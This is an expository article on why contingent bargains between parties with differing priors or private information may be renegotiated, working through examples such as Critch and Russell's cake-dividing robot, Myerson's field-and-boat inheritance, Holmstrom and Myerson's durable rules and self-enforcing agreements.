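# Dynamic inconsistency of bargains between parties with different priors

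## Why a bargain made under different beliefs may not last

A bargain is dynamically inconsistent when the parties would agree to one set of terms before a piece of evidence arrives and a different set afterwards, although only their knowledge has changed. Parties who hold different beliefs about the evidence are prone to strike such bargains. Each thinks the evidence will probably turn out in its favour, so both can expect to gain from terms that depend on it. When the evidence favours one party, the other has in effect lost a bet and may want to reopen the deal. Economists and statisticians have studied the problem since the early 1980s. It arises in contracts, treaties, joint ventures, panels of experts who must settle on one policy, and computer scientists' work on machines that act for several owners.

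For example, a laboratory might sell the rights to a drug before its clinical trial. The laboratory's prior, the probability it assigns before seeing the evidence, is 80% that the drug works, while the investor's is 40%. They agree that a drug that works has a 90% chance of passing the trial and that a useless one has a 30% chance. The laboratory therefore expects a pass with probability 78%, and the investor with probability 54%. If the drug passes, Bayes' rule gives each party a posterior, the probability it assigns after taking the evidence into account. The laboratory's posterior is 92% and the investor's is 67%, so their disagreement narrows but remains.

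Before the trial, both parties can expect to profit from the difference between their priors. The investor could promise to pay the laboratory $100 million if the drug passes, in return for $66 million off the price. Under the laboratory's prior the promise is worth $78 million, and under the investor's it costs $54 million, so each expects to gain $12 million. This is a contingent agreement, which specifies what the parties will do for each possible piece of evidence.

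Economists call the time before any evidence arrives *ex ante*, which for the drug is the day of signing. The *interim* stage comes after some evidence but before the outcome, as on the morning after the trial. The *ex post* stage comes once no uncertainty remains, which for the drug is years later, when everyone knows whether it works. An agreement is ex ante Pareto optimal when no other agreement would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's, with each party's expected utility calculated from its own prior. A flat price for the drug is not ex ante Pareto optimal, because adding the promise and the discount raises both parties' expected utility.

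Usually many agreements pass, and the parties still have to choose among them. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they reach no agreement. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) uses it to model experts who share the same goals and differ only in their priors. If the flat price is the disagreement point for the laboratory and the investor, a discount of $66 million gives a product of 12 × 12 = 144 and a discount of $60 million gives 18 × 6 = 108, so the even division of the gain ranks higher under Nash's rule.

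### Disagreement that survives talking

Whether the laboratory and the investor would still disagree after talking depends on why they disagree. If they began with the same prior but have read different reports, each can learn from the other's opinion. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

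*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) builds on a 1982 model by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis in which people take turns making announcements. After each announcement, the listeners rule out every state of the world in which the speaker would have announced something else, until nobody has anything left to rule out. Speakers with a common prior cannot disagree forever, but the paper points out that speakers with different priors may.

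The same process undermines bets. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two people who discuss a possible contingent agreement while each holds private information. Each learns something about what the other knows from the other's willingness to accept the bet. If they share a prior, and each knows what kinds of thing the other could have learned, discussing the bet reveals enough to make it unacceptable. Under those assumptions, a frank conversation would lead the parties to abandon the promise and the discount, and the problem would not arise.

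The key premise is the common prior assumption. Aumann defended it by arguing that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for it from how people come to have priors, and requires a person's prior to fit that person's beliefs about its origin. Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Under Hanson's requirement, neither can believe that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was equally likely to have switched their priors. Each must think that their own prior would have been different if the universe had been different, and that the other astronomer's prior follows the truth only as far as it follows their own. Genes do not work like that, because chance decides which of two siblings inherits a tendency to optimism. People who agree about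 such origins must therefore share a prior. However, the argument applies only to people who accept Hanson's requirement, and it does not establish which of two people who disagree should give way.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have different utilities but not different probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each decision maker. Morris also argues that, by Aumann's theorem, the assumption rules out public disagreement between rational people, and so misses something important about the world, where apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman objects that Aumann's proof also needs common knowledge of which prior people share, of the fact that they all update on it by Bayes' rule, and of two further facts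 about how their knowledge works. Weakening any one of these four conditions lets Lederman construct examples in which people share a prior but openly disagree. So although people do disagree in public, this is weaker evidence of different priors than Morris supposed.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023), a reprint of a 1998 article, Gul argues that if the prior is only a device for describing what people now believe about one another's beliefs, it makes no sense to speak of a stage at which they held it, or to claim that they held it in common. This objection matters less for bargains, where the prior stage is an actual date.

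Shared experience does not always remove differences in priors, though a practical defence of common priors is that it will. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) examine this defence in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, using two individuals who watch the same infinite sequence of signals. They note that earlier results assumed the individuals were certain how to interpret the signals. Researchers often lack that certainty. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo cite work on capital punishment in which models that differ only in plausible statistical assumptions imply anything from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lost. Both sides can study all the data and still disagree, because the data never show what would have happened under the other policy.

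Models of AI can implicitly assume a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) finds this assumption in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which a machine learns a person's goals by working alongside them, because both share one distribution over starting states. Critch and Russell (2017) drop the assumption in *Servant of Many Masters*. They study a machine that acts for people with different priors, and they suppose that these people know one another's priors and have reached a "persistent disagreement", in which neither wishes to revise their beliefs any further after hearing what the other believes. A bargaining problem requires only that the parties still differ after saying what they are going to say, whether or not ideal reasoners would.

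### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot will divide it by a rule they choose beforehand. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

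Suppose they tell the robot to give everything to Alice if the cake is red and everything to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, by his own prior, expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. An equal split would give each of them 20 for certain.

| Rule for the robot | Red cake: Alice, Bob | Green cake: Alice, Bob | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to whoever was right | 30, 0 | 0, 30 | 27 | 27 |
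| Equal split | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake by the toss of a fair coin | 15, 15 on average | 15, 15 on average | 15 | 15 |

The coin toss serves as a comparison. Alice and Bob each value the first half of the cake at 20 and the second half at only 10 more, so neither likes gambling with cake for its own sake. They accept the bet on colour because each is confident of winning. The bet is worth 30p to someone who expects to win with probability p, which exceeds 20 only if p is above two-thirds, so with a milder disagreement they would keep the equal split.

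No rule improves on the bet for both of them. Add the two expected utilities together. In that sum, what happens to a red cake counts with weight 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving it all to Alice contributes 27, halving it 20, and giving it all to Bob 3. A green cake is the mirror image. The sum can therefore never exceed 54, and the bet reaches 54, which makes it ex ante Pareto optimal. If nobody gets any cake without an agreement, so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), the bet is also the Nash bargaining solution: two numbers that add up to at most 54 have their largest product at 27 × 27 = 729, against 400 for the equal split. (Critch and Russell prove a general theorem behind the example, on how an optimal rule shifts weight towards the party whose prior predicted better.)

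The cake turns out to be red, so under the rule Alice gets 30 and Bob gets nothing. If they scrap the rule and bargain afresh by Nash's method, again from (0, 0), their old beliefs about the colour no longer matter. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30 × 0 = 0, tossing a coin for it scores 15 × 15 = 225, and splitting it equally scores 20 × 20 = 400. They therefore split it equally, and Alice drops from 30 to 20 while Bob rises from 0 to 20. If the cake had been green, they would have reached the same split with the roles reversed.

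If both foresee this, they know from the start that the bet will not hold and that each will end up with half a cake whatever its colour. Each then expects 20 instead of 27. Bob is the one who gains from reopening the deal if the cake is red, but his expected payoff still falls by 7 because, under his own prior, he was very likely to win the bet.

The outcome depends on the disagreement point being (0, 0). If Alice could have insisted on the rule they signed, the disagreement point after a red cake would have been (30, 0). She could not have got more than 30, and Bob could have gained only by taking from her share, so bargaining again would have changed nothing.

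### No change that both parties want

More generally, if two parties make a contingent agreement that is Pareto-optimal ex ante, they will never both want to change it after seeing public evidence.

The proof is short. Let the agreement x lay down terms x(e) for each possible piece of evidence e. Party i gives e the prior probability Pᵢ(e) and, once it has seen e, expects utility Vᵢ(x(e), e) from those terms. Before the evidence arrives, party i's expected utility is the sum over all e of

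Pᵢ(e) × Vᵢ(x(e), e).

Suppose that some evidence e\* arrives, that both parties had given it a positive probability, and that both now prefer different terms y. Go back to the day of signing and write y into the agreement in place of x(e\*), leaving everything else alone. Party i's expected utility on that day changes by

Pᵢ(e\*) × [Vᵢ(y, e\*) − Vᵢ(x(e\*), e\*)].

Both factors are positive for both parties, so both would have preferred the amended agreement from the start. This contradicts the assumption that the original was ex ante Pareto optimal. The argument holds however much the priors differ, because each party multiplies its own gain by its own probability and only the sign of the product matters. It also holds if one party gains and the other is indifferent.

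Alice and Bob are also each consistent over time, unlike a dieter who resolves to skip dessert and then orders it. If someone had asked Bob beforehand what he would like the robot to do with a red cake, he would have asked for as much of it as possible, and he wants the same now. He gave up the red cake in exchange for the green one, and a green cake is no longer possible.

The inconsistency comes from the rule that combines the two parties' preferences. Before the cake arrives, Bob's good prospects with a green cake make up for his bad ones with a red cake, and only his overall expectation enters the Nash product. Once the cake is red, keeping the bet makes Bob's term in the product zero. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo say that Nash bargaining and Bayesian updating do not commute, meaning that bargaining before updating can lead to a different outcome from bargaining afterwards.

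The proof assumes that the terms could have depended on the evidence. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob both think red and green equally likely, and so agree on an unconditional equal split. The baker then sends a note that convinces Alice that red is 90% likely and Bob that green is 90% likely. Both now prefer the bet on colour, which each values at 27, to the equal split, which each values at 20. If they had foreseen the note, they could have written the switch into the agreement and would have had no reason to renegotiate.

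Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, works out which beliefs prevent such trades. Zhang (2011), in slides of the same title on Morris's article, gives the condition for signals that become public. An efficient allocation that does not depend on the signals stays efficient if and only if the traders interpret the signals as if they agreed on how likely each signal is in each state of the world. Alice and Bob fail this condition because they read the baker's note in opposite ways.

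### How the deal comes undone

After public evidence arrives, any proposed change to a well-made agreement will face opposition from at least one party. The agreement can be undone only if something overrides that party or one of the proof's assumptions fails.

The loser may leave or obstruct the other party. Bob gets nothing from a red cake, so he risks nothing by locking the kitchen door. If Alice cannot reach the cake without him, the disagreement point is back at (0, 0). Critch and Russell suggest that parties might negotiate more successfully if their contracts settled bets openly, but only if the parties stay willing to honour the contract once they know who has won. They think that in real life the parties usually keep some control over the machine after building it, but they leave that case to later work.

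A group may apply its bargaining rule again without anyone breaking a promise. For example, a committee may decide each question as it arises and meet only after the data are in. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo treat bargaining before the data arrive as the ideal, but consider it unrealistic in many settings because the group has to plan for every data set it might see, and everyone has to believe that it will refuse all later attempts to renegotiate. As an example of such commitment in practice, they cite pre-analysis plans, in which researchers commit to a method before they see the data. Federal agencies and research journals increasingly enforce these plans.

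A court or regulator may also review the deal using its own probabilities. A judge who thinks red and green equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each party and the equal split at 20, and so would conclude that both are better off without the bet. Any judge whose probability for red is between one-third and two-thirds would reach the same conclusion. If the cake turns out to be red, a judge who adds up utilities gets a total of 30 under the bet and 40 under the split. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain why a judge might feel entitled to interfere. An observer has to accept people's utilities, which are neither correct nor incorrect, but can use evidence to dispute their probabilities. Alice and Bob also favour the bet for opposite reasons, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity, and some economists do not count such a bet as a gain.

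The proof needs evidence that both parties can see, so private information also undermines it. If Bob has peeked under the lid and suddenly offers to share the cake equally, Alice can infer that it is probably red. Proposals and votes then reveal information, and the parties' reactions to them become hard to predict. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, give an example in which everyone may reject a decision rule that is efficient given people's incentives to misreport what they know. Part of the result for public evidence does carry over. Holmstrom and Myerson also showed that checking such a rule on events that are common knowledge is enough to establish that it is efficient. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* extends this to parties whose beliefs need not come from any prior.

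The proof multiplies each party's gain by that party's prior probability of the event, so a gain counts for nothing if the party gave the event a probability of zero. If Alice and Bob were both certain that the cake would not be blue, no instruction for a blue cake could affect what either of them expected to gain, and a Pareto-optimal agreement could require the robot to throw a blue cake away. Critch and Russell observe that an optimal policy can do anything after evidence of probability zero. If a blue cake does turn up, both parties want new terms, but Bayes' rule gives them no posterior to bargain with. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo exclude this case by assuming that every expert gives every possible signal a positive probability. If only Bob had been certain that the cake would not be red, he would have let Alice have all of a red cake for nothing in return, and only he would want to reopen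 the deal when a red cake appeared.

An agreement has no terms for an event that nobody thought of. Zhang's slides include an initial period, before the ex ante one, in which the traders do not yet know that any signals will come and assign probabilities only to the facts that affect their payoffs. No agreement they make in that period can mention the signals. Similarly, the laboratory and the investor may have terms for a trial that passes or fails but none for a trial that the regulator halts halfway through.

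## 1981–1985: Bargaining before or after uncertainty is resolved

Parties who agree about every probability can still strike a bargain that one of them later wants to reopen. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied how a group's choice depends on whether the group chooses before or after learning the outcome of an uncertain event.

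Suppose an uncle will toss a fair coin to decide whether Clara and David inherit a field or a boat. They can share either one in any proportion, but if they fail to agree, neither gets anything. The whole field is worth 10 to each of them. The whole boat is worth 10 to Clara but only 2 to David, who gets seasick. If they inherit the field, they can reach any outcome with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10, where u₁ is Clara's utility and u₂ is David's. If they inherit the boat, they can reach any outcome with u₁/10 + u₂/2 ≤ 1.

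If they wait for the coin and then use the Nash bargaining solution, they will halve whatever they inherit. Half the field is worth 5 to each of them, while half the boat is worth 5 to Clara and 1 to David. Before the toss, Clara therefore expects 5 and David expects 3.

If they bargain before the toss, they can agree that David will take the whole field and Clara the whole boat. Each then has an even chance of 10 and expects 5, so the product of their gains is 25, against 15 for halving. No other plan gives a higher product. If Clara took some of the field, David would lose as much as she gained, which would lower the product because their expected gains start out equal. If David took some of the boat, Clara would lose five times what he gained.

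The coin lands, and they inherit the field. Clara gets nothing, although she never disagreed with David about the odds. If she can block the deal, they bargain again from (0, 0) and halve the field. David would have the same complaint if they inherited the boat. If both foresee this, Clara again expects 5 and David 3, so the whole loss falls on David. He would pay for a commitment that makes both of them carry out the plan however the coin lands, but Clara expects 5 with or without one.

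### Rules that do not depend on timing

Myerson's theorems concern rules that pick one outcome from each set of feasible utilities. Let the parties face the set S with probability p and the set T with probability 1 − p. Before they know which it will be, they can plan an outcome for each, so the expected utilities within their reach form the averaged set pS + (1 − p)T. A rule F is linear if

F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T).

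Under a linear rule, everyone's expected utility is the same whether the group chooses before or after uncertainty is resolved. Myerson proved that a linear rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with a fixed bargaining weight for each person.

A weighted sum passes the test because the field and the boat contribute to it separately, so the best plan combines the best choice for each. Suppose David's utility has a weight of 2 and Clara's a weight of 1. The field then adds 20 to the sum if David gets it and 10 if Clara does, while the boat adds 4 if David gets it and 10 if Clara does. David should therefore get the field and Clara the boat, whether they choose before or after the toss.

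For the converse, suppose a linear rule picks a from S and b from T. Before the uncertainty is resolved, it must pick the average of a and b, and this average must be Pareto optimal. Any Pareto-optimal point of a convex set maximises some weighted sum, and the average can do so only if a maximises the same sum in S and b maximises it in T. Repeating the argument with more sets shows that the rule must maximise the same weighted sum in all of them.

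Nash's solution fails because its implicit weights change with the problem. The even split of the field maximises u₁ + u₂, but the even split of the boat maximises u₁ + 5u₂, which gives David's utility five times the weight of Clara's. This leaves room for a trade before the toss. David can give Clara his half of the boat in return for her half of the field. He loses 1 and she gains 5 on the boat, while she loses 5 and he gains 5 on the field.

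Ties are a complication, because with equal weights every division of the field gives the same sum. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that, for two people, the linear rules that satisfy a weak form of Pareto optimality are exactly the utilitarian rules with what they call egalitarian tie-breaking.

Myerson's other theorem replaces linearity with concavity, which requires only that nobody expects less from choosing early:

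F(pS + (1 − p)T) ≥ pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T) for each person.

It also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing outcomes the group would not have chosen does not change its choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy these conditions and Pareto optimality. An egalitarian rule gives everyone the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible.

| Rule | Field: Clara, David | Boat: Clara, David | Expected: Clara, David |
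|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, after the toss | 5, 5 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Nash, before the toss | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Egalitarian, after the toss | 5, 5 | 1.67, 1.67 | 3.33, 3.33 |
| Egalitarian, before the toss | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Weighted sum (David's weight 2), before or after | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Under the egalitarian rule, Clara and David both gain by settling early. They still have to keep to the plan afterwards, because an egalitarian who looked only at the field would divide it equally.

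Nash's solution meets the other two conditions and is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so in some problems it must give somebody a reason to wait. This happens if the boat is replaced with a right of way across a neighbour's land, which both can use in full and which is worth 10 to Clara and 1 to David. If they bargain after the toss, they get (5, 5) from the field or (10, 1) from the right of way, so Clara expects 7.5 and David 3. If they bargain before it, Nash's solution gives Clara less of the field to offset her larger gain from the right of way, and each expects 5.25, so Clara prefers to wait.

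Weighted sums avoid all this, but they require someone to compare Clara's utility with David's. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that the standard theory of utility gives no basis for this comparison, and that people could manipulate the result by declaring their utilities on a different scale. Changing the scale does not affect Nash's solution, but that is an advantage only if the scale carries no information. In an example from the 2026 version of *Rational Bargaining*, two people want the same item. One would pay $100 for it and the other $50, but a rule that ignores scale has to treat them as if both would pay $50.

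Relative utilitarianism is a compromise that rescales each person's utility so that disagreement counts as 0 and that person's best available outcome as 1, and then adds the results. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, derived it by replacing Nash's independence condition with a weak form of linearity. Relative utilitarianism does not fully remove the timing effect for Clara and David. David's best outcome is worth 10 if they inherit the field, 2 if they inherit the boat, and an expected 6 before the toss, so the scale depends on whether they bargain before or after the toss. Before the toss, only the plan that gives David the field and Clara the boat has the highest total, but afterward every division of either inheritance gives the same total.

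### What different priors add

Now suppose there is no coin and the uncle has already decided. Clara is 80% sure that he chose the boat, and David is 80% sure that he chose the field. The plan that gives David the field and Clara the boat is now worth 8 to each of them. If they wait and halve the inheritance, Clara expects 5 and David expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. So if they fail to commit, Clara loses 3 and David loses 3.8 by their own priors. With the coin, she lost nothing and he lost 2. Disagreement makes the plan more attractive to both at the start but does not change what the loser can gain by reopening it.

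Fixed weights no longer guarantee consistency either. Suppose Clara's utility has a weight of 1 and David's a weight of ½. Before the news, Clara thinks the probability of inheriting the field is 0.2, and David thinks it is 0.8. Giving the field to Clara therefore adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the weighted sum, and giving it to David adds ½ × 0.8 × 10 = 4, so the plan is to give it to David. Once they know that they have inherited the field, both probabilities become 1, and giving it to Clara adds 10 while giving it to David adds 5. Maximizing the same weighted sum now gives the field to Clara. This could not happen with a common prior, because both amounts would be multiplied by the same probability and the news would not change which was larger.

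Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, describe a general form of this difficulty, an impossibility theorem that Mongin proved in the 1990s. When a group's members differ in both beliefs and tastes, the group's preferences cannot in general respect every unanimous preference and also take the form of expected utility under a single probability distribution. With a common prior, Clara and David could avoid the timing effect by replacing Nash's solution with a weighted sum of their utilities. With different priors, they would also have to either forgo some deals that both of them want or stop using their original weights when news arrives.

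### When each party knows something different

In these examples, both parties learn the news at the same time. Public news never makes both of them want to change a contingent agreement that was Pareto-optimal ex ante, but private information can, even if they started with the same prior.

Holmstrom and Myerson distinguished six concepts of efficiency. They measured welfare ex ante, interim or ex post, in each case with or without incentive constraints. Interim here means that each person knows only their own private information. Incentive constraints limit the comparison to rules under which people would report their information honestly.

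| Stage | Ignoring incentive constraints | Respecting incentive constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | No feasible rule raises one person's expected utility without lowering another's | The same, among rules that induce honest reports |
| Interim | No feasible rule helps one person, given something that person might know, without hurting someone, given something they might know | The same, among rules that induce honest reports |
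| Ex post | No feasible rule helps someone in one state of the world without hurting someone in some state | The same, among rules that induce honest reports |

Within each column, efficiency at an earlier stage implies efficiency at a later one, because a change that helps some people and hurts nobody, whatever they have learned, also raises expected utility before they learn it. Yet everyone may reject an efficient rule once they have their private information, as in Holmstrom and Myerson's example, even though no other rule is better for everyone in every case.

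The following numerical example produces such a rejection. Eva and Finn must choose project A, B or C. Eva is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and Finn is equally likely to be insured or uninsured. Each knows their own type but not the other's.

| Project | Eva if cautious | Eva if bold | Finn if insured | Finn if uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
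| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

They adopt a rule in advance. If Finn reports that he is uninsured, they choose B. If he reports that he is insured, they choose A if Eva says she is cautious and C if she says she is bold. Eva does best by telling the truth. If an insured Finn tells the truth, he has an even chance of getting 2 or 0, so he expects 1, the same as he would get by claiming to be uninsured. An uninsured Finn gets 1 if he tells the truth and expects −3 if he lies. Averaged over what they might learn, Eva's expected payoff is 4 and Finn's is 1, and no rule that induces honest reports gives a higher total.

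Eva now learns that she is cautious. Under the rule she expects 1.5, so she proposes that they choose A instead, which gives her 2. Finn expects only 1 under the rule and would get 2 from A whether or not he is insured, so both vote to scrap the rule.

The damage occurs when Eva is bold. She will not propose A, and Finn can infer her type from her silence. An insured Finn then knows that an honest report will lead to C, so he claims to be uninsured to get B. Bold Eva ends up with 4 instead of an expected 6.5. When the parties know that such a vote is possible, they end up with A if Eva is cautious and B if she is bold. At the outset, Eva expects 3 instead of 4 and Finn expects 1.5 instead of 1, so their total falls from 5 to 4.5. The rule worked only while Finn was unsure of Eva's type, and the chance to renegotiate removes that uncertainty.

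Holmstrom and Myerson called a decision rule durable if it can withstand this kind of unanimous rejection, and they proved that some rules are both efficient and durable. A group that cannot prevent later votes can therefore look for a durable rule, but it may have to give up a rule it would have preferred before anyone learned anything.

Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, reformulated the problem in terms of when people can commit. If they can agree on a mechanism before they receive their private information, there are reasons to expect them to reach an incentive-efficient outcome. If they negotiate afterwards, their proposals reveal information, which may make some of those outcomes unattainable. Crawford also found at least one set of negotiation rules under which late bargainers can achieve everything that early commitment would have allowed.

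Bargaining is also harder when the parties' alternatives to a deal are secret. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) proves that when two people divide a surplus and each privately knows what they would get without agreement, an efficient mechanism cannot make the division depend on those fallbacks, because anyone could claim to have a good one. If Clara has a buyer waiting elsewhere and nobody can check, her threat to walk away cannot improve her share without some risk that the deal collapses. Public evidence about the buyer would remove that problem, because the two parties could write terms for it into their agreement.

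### Writing the later bargain into the contract

One apparent remedy is to work out in advance what the parties would agree to after each piece of evidence, and make those the terms. Nobody would then gain by asking for a fresh round of Nash bargaining. Clara and David would agree to halve whatever comes, and David would be worse off by 2. de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, found that the same kind of inefficiency normally arises when the parties' private information becomes public by the time they carry out the contract.

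In their example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier negotiate over future profits. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the laptop maker knows whether its other components will be old or new. Each thinks there is an even chance that the other's parts will be new. Profits will be $12 million with old components and either chip, $9 million with new components and an old chip, and $15 million if everything is new. The laptop maker cares only about its expected income, but the supplier is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its income.

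Nash bargaining over a known profit gives the supplier one-third of it. A contract that copies this result pays the supplier $4 million if the other components are old, whether its chip is old or new. If the other components are new, it pays $3 million for an old chip and $5 million for a new one. A supplier that knows its chip is new therefore has an even chance of getting $4 million or $5 million, and one that knows its chip is old has an even chance of getting $3 million or $4 million. A better contract would pay $4.5 million for a new chip and $3.5 million for an old one, regardless of the other components. The supplier would bear no risk, and the laptop maker would still expect $8 million whether the other components are old or new.

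De Clippel and colleagues showed that in smooth bargaining problems, a contract that reproduces the ex post Nash solution is generically inefficient at the interim stage. When such a contract is efficient, rescaling one party's utility in a single state makes it inefficient, provided each party has at least two possible types. As with the field and the boat, this happens because the Nash solution sets the trade-off between the parties separately in each state, while efficiency requires the trade-offs to be consistent across states.

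They also studied a bargaining game in which each side proposes a complete contingent contract, then either insists on it or shows that it is willing to accept the other's. As the risk of breakdown from insisting shrinks towards zero, the efficient agreements the game can produce coincide, under mild conditions, with a solution Myerson proposed in 1984. In the laptop example, that solution is the contract with fixed payments of $3.5 million and $4.5 million. The results extend to parties with different priors. Because the information becomes verifiable, the contract needs no incentives for honest reporting, and interim efficiency and durability then coincide. But the parties still have to honour the contract after they see who did well from it.

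### Evening out the chances twice

People with no stake in a deal may also want to revise it. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's solution is a coin toss, which it ranks above giving the item to either person directly. Someone who maximises expected utility could not strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes, because its value is the average of theirs. And if tossing a coin is better than handing the item to the winner, the loser can ask for another toss after the first.

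In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond in such a position. A computer divided ten lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, and each subject divided ten more. One of the 20 tickets then won a $10 donation for the family holding it. In the main versions of the experiment, subjects made their division before the draw. If one of their own ten tickets won, they learned this but not which ticket it was, and unexpectedly got a chance to divide the ten again.

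Suppose the computer gave all its tickets to family A. A subject who wanted equal chances would give the other ten to family B. After learning that one of those ten had won, the subject might split them five and five. Each step looks fair by itself, but someone who always does this gives family A a 75% chance of the donation: 50% from the computer's tickets plus half of the remaining 50%.

The most common pattern, found in 44.3% of 478 pairs of decisions, was that subjects first evened out the overall chances and then switched to five tickets each. They evened out the overall chances and kept their division in only 17.2% of pairs. Experience with both kinds of decision did not weaken the pattern. Most subjects were not indifferent about the initial split, either. In a separate version, the experimenters offered to add $5 to the prize if subjects gave all their tickets to the family they had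 favoured less, and subjects declined 47% of the time.

If people regard these switches as mistakes, they should want to prevent them. Another 72 subjects had four rounds to notice their own habits, and could then give up the chance to revise. They chose to give it up 40.6% of the time and to keep it 30.2% of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. Revisions fell from 65.3% of decisions to 36.8%. However, the subjects most inclined to switch were disproportionately likely to keep the option, and some of those who gave it up may only have wanted to avoid answering twice. When the experimenters asked for complete plans in advance, many subjects evened out the overall chances and also gave instructions for the later switch. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable attachment to the simple rule of dividing equally whatever chance has not yet settled. They argue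 that a society of such people might adopt a policy to equalise opportunities and then undo it by consensus once it knew the winners.

This suggests that a contingent agreement cannot rely on disinterested third parties to defend it, even when nobody disputes the odds. It is much weaker evidence about agreements between people with different priors. The families had not agreed to a gamble, and neither had staked anything on a belief about the draw. An arbitrator might have less sympathy for someone who had confidently accepted a bet and lost, since research that Andreoni and colleagues cite found people especially unwilling to accept inequalities due to luck rather than choice. They know of only one earlier experiment, by Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2016), in which people with a stake in an allocation could revise it after learning more. Those players sometimes did so, but possibly because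 they had changed their beliefs about each other's choices or found self-serving reasons to ask for more.

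## 1990s and 2000s: Agreements without full enforcement, and waiting for evidence

If no court will enforce an agreement, it lasts only as long as each party prefers staying to leaving. An agreement is self-enforcing if, at every date and whatever has happened so far, each party expects to get at least as much by staying as by leaving.

The loser of a single bet has little reason to carry on, but a series of bets can provide one. Suppose that Alice and Bob, who bet on the colour of a cake, now receive a cake every week. Each cake comes from a different baker, so it tells them nothing about the next one, and each of them is always 90% sure of winning. This week Bob loses. He can lock the kitchen door and force an equal split worth 20, but that ends the betting, and every later cake will bring him another equal split. If he accepts his loss, he gets nothing now but expects 27 instead of 20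 from each later cake. Let δ be his discount factor, the value he places today on one unit of utility next week. He accepts the loss if

7δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20,

which requires δ to be at least 20/27, or about 0.74. If all the cakes came from one baker, Bob would learn from his losses. Once he put his chance of winning below two-thirds, he would value the bet less than an equal split, and nothing would keep him in.

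Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied relationships in which one party must honour the current terms while the other can take the benefit and default. A worker can collect a wage and shirk, or a borrower can keep a loan. Ray proved that if this temptation matters, every efficient self-enforcing agreement eventually settles into the best possible terms for the party able to default. A raise promised for next year gives the worker an extra reason not to shirk this year, so efficient agreements postpone the worker's reward. If pay must always at least compensate for the effort and the employer has a strong bargaining position, the worker at first gains almost nothing while the hours grow longer. Later the wage jumps and the employer's profit falls to zero.

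Some of the possible surplus is still lost. Suppose that h hours of work produce $h and cost the worker h²/20 in effort, that the discount factor δ is 0.5, and that a worker who shirks gets 1.6 in every later period. A ten-hour day would create the largest surplus, but even a worker who received the whole $10 would get 10 in total by working forever and 11.6 by taking one day's wage and shirking. The longest sustainable day is eight hours, at which a worker paid the full $8 gets 9.6 either way.

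### How bargaining weights move

Limited enforcement also changes how much weight an agreement gives each party. Grace and Hugo farm neighbouring fields. Each year one of them harvests 3 tonnes of grain and the other 1 tonne, and each is equally likely to have the larger harvest. Both have logarithmic utility, so an efficient agreement divides the grain in proportion to their bargaining weights. With equal weights and full enforcement, each would eat 2 tonnes every year.

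Now suppose that δ is 0.6 and that either of them can stop sharing for good. When Grace has the better harvest, she would rather leave than give up a whole tonne, but she will give up as much as 0.41 tonnes. The best self-enforcing agreement therefore raises her weight to about 1.8 times Hugo's, which leaves her with 2.59 tonnes and him with 1.41. If she has the better harvest again the next year, the weights stay the same. When Hugo has the better harvest, those weights would leave him with only 1.41 of his own 3 tonnes, so his weight rises until he too keeps 2.59.

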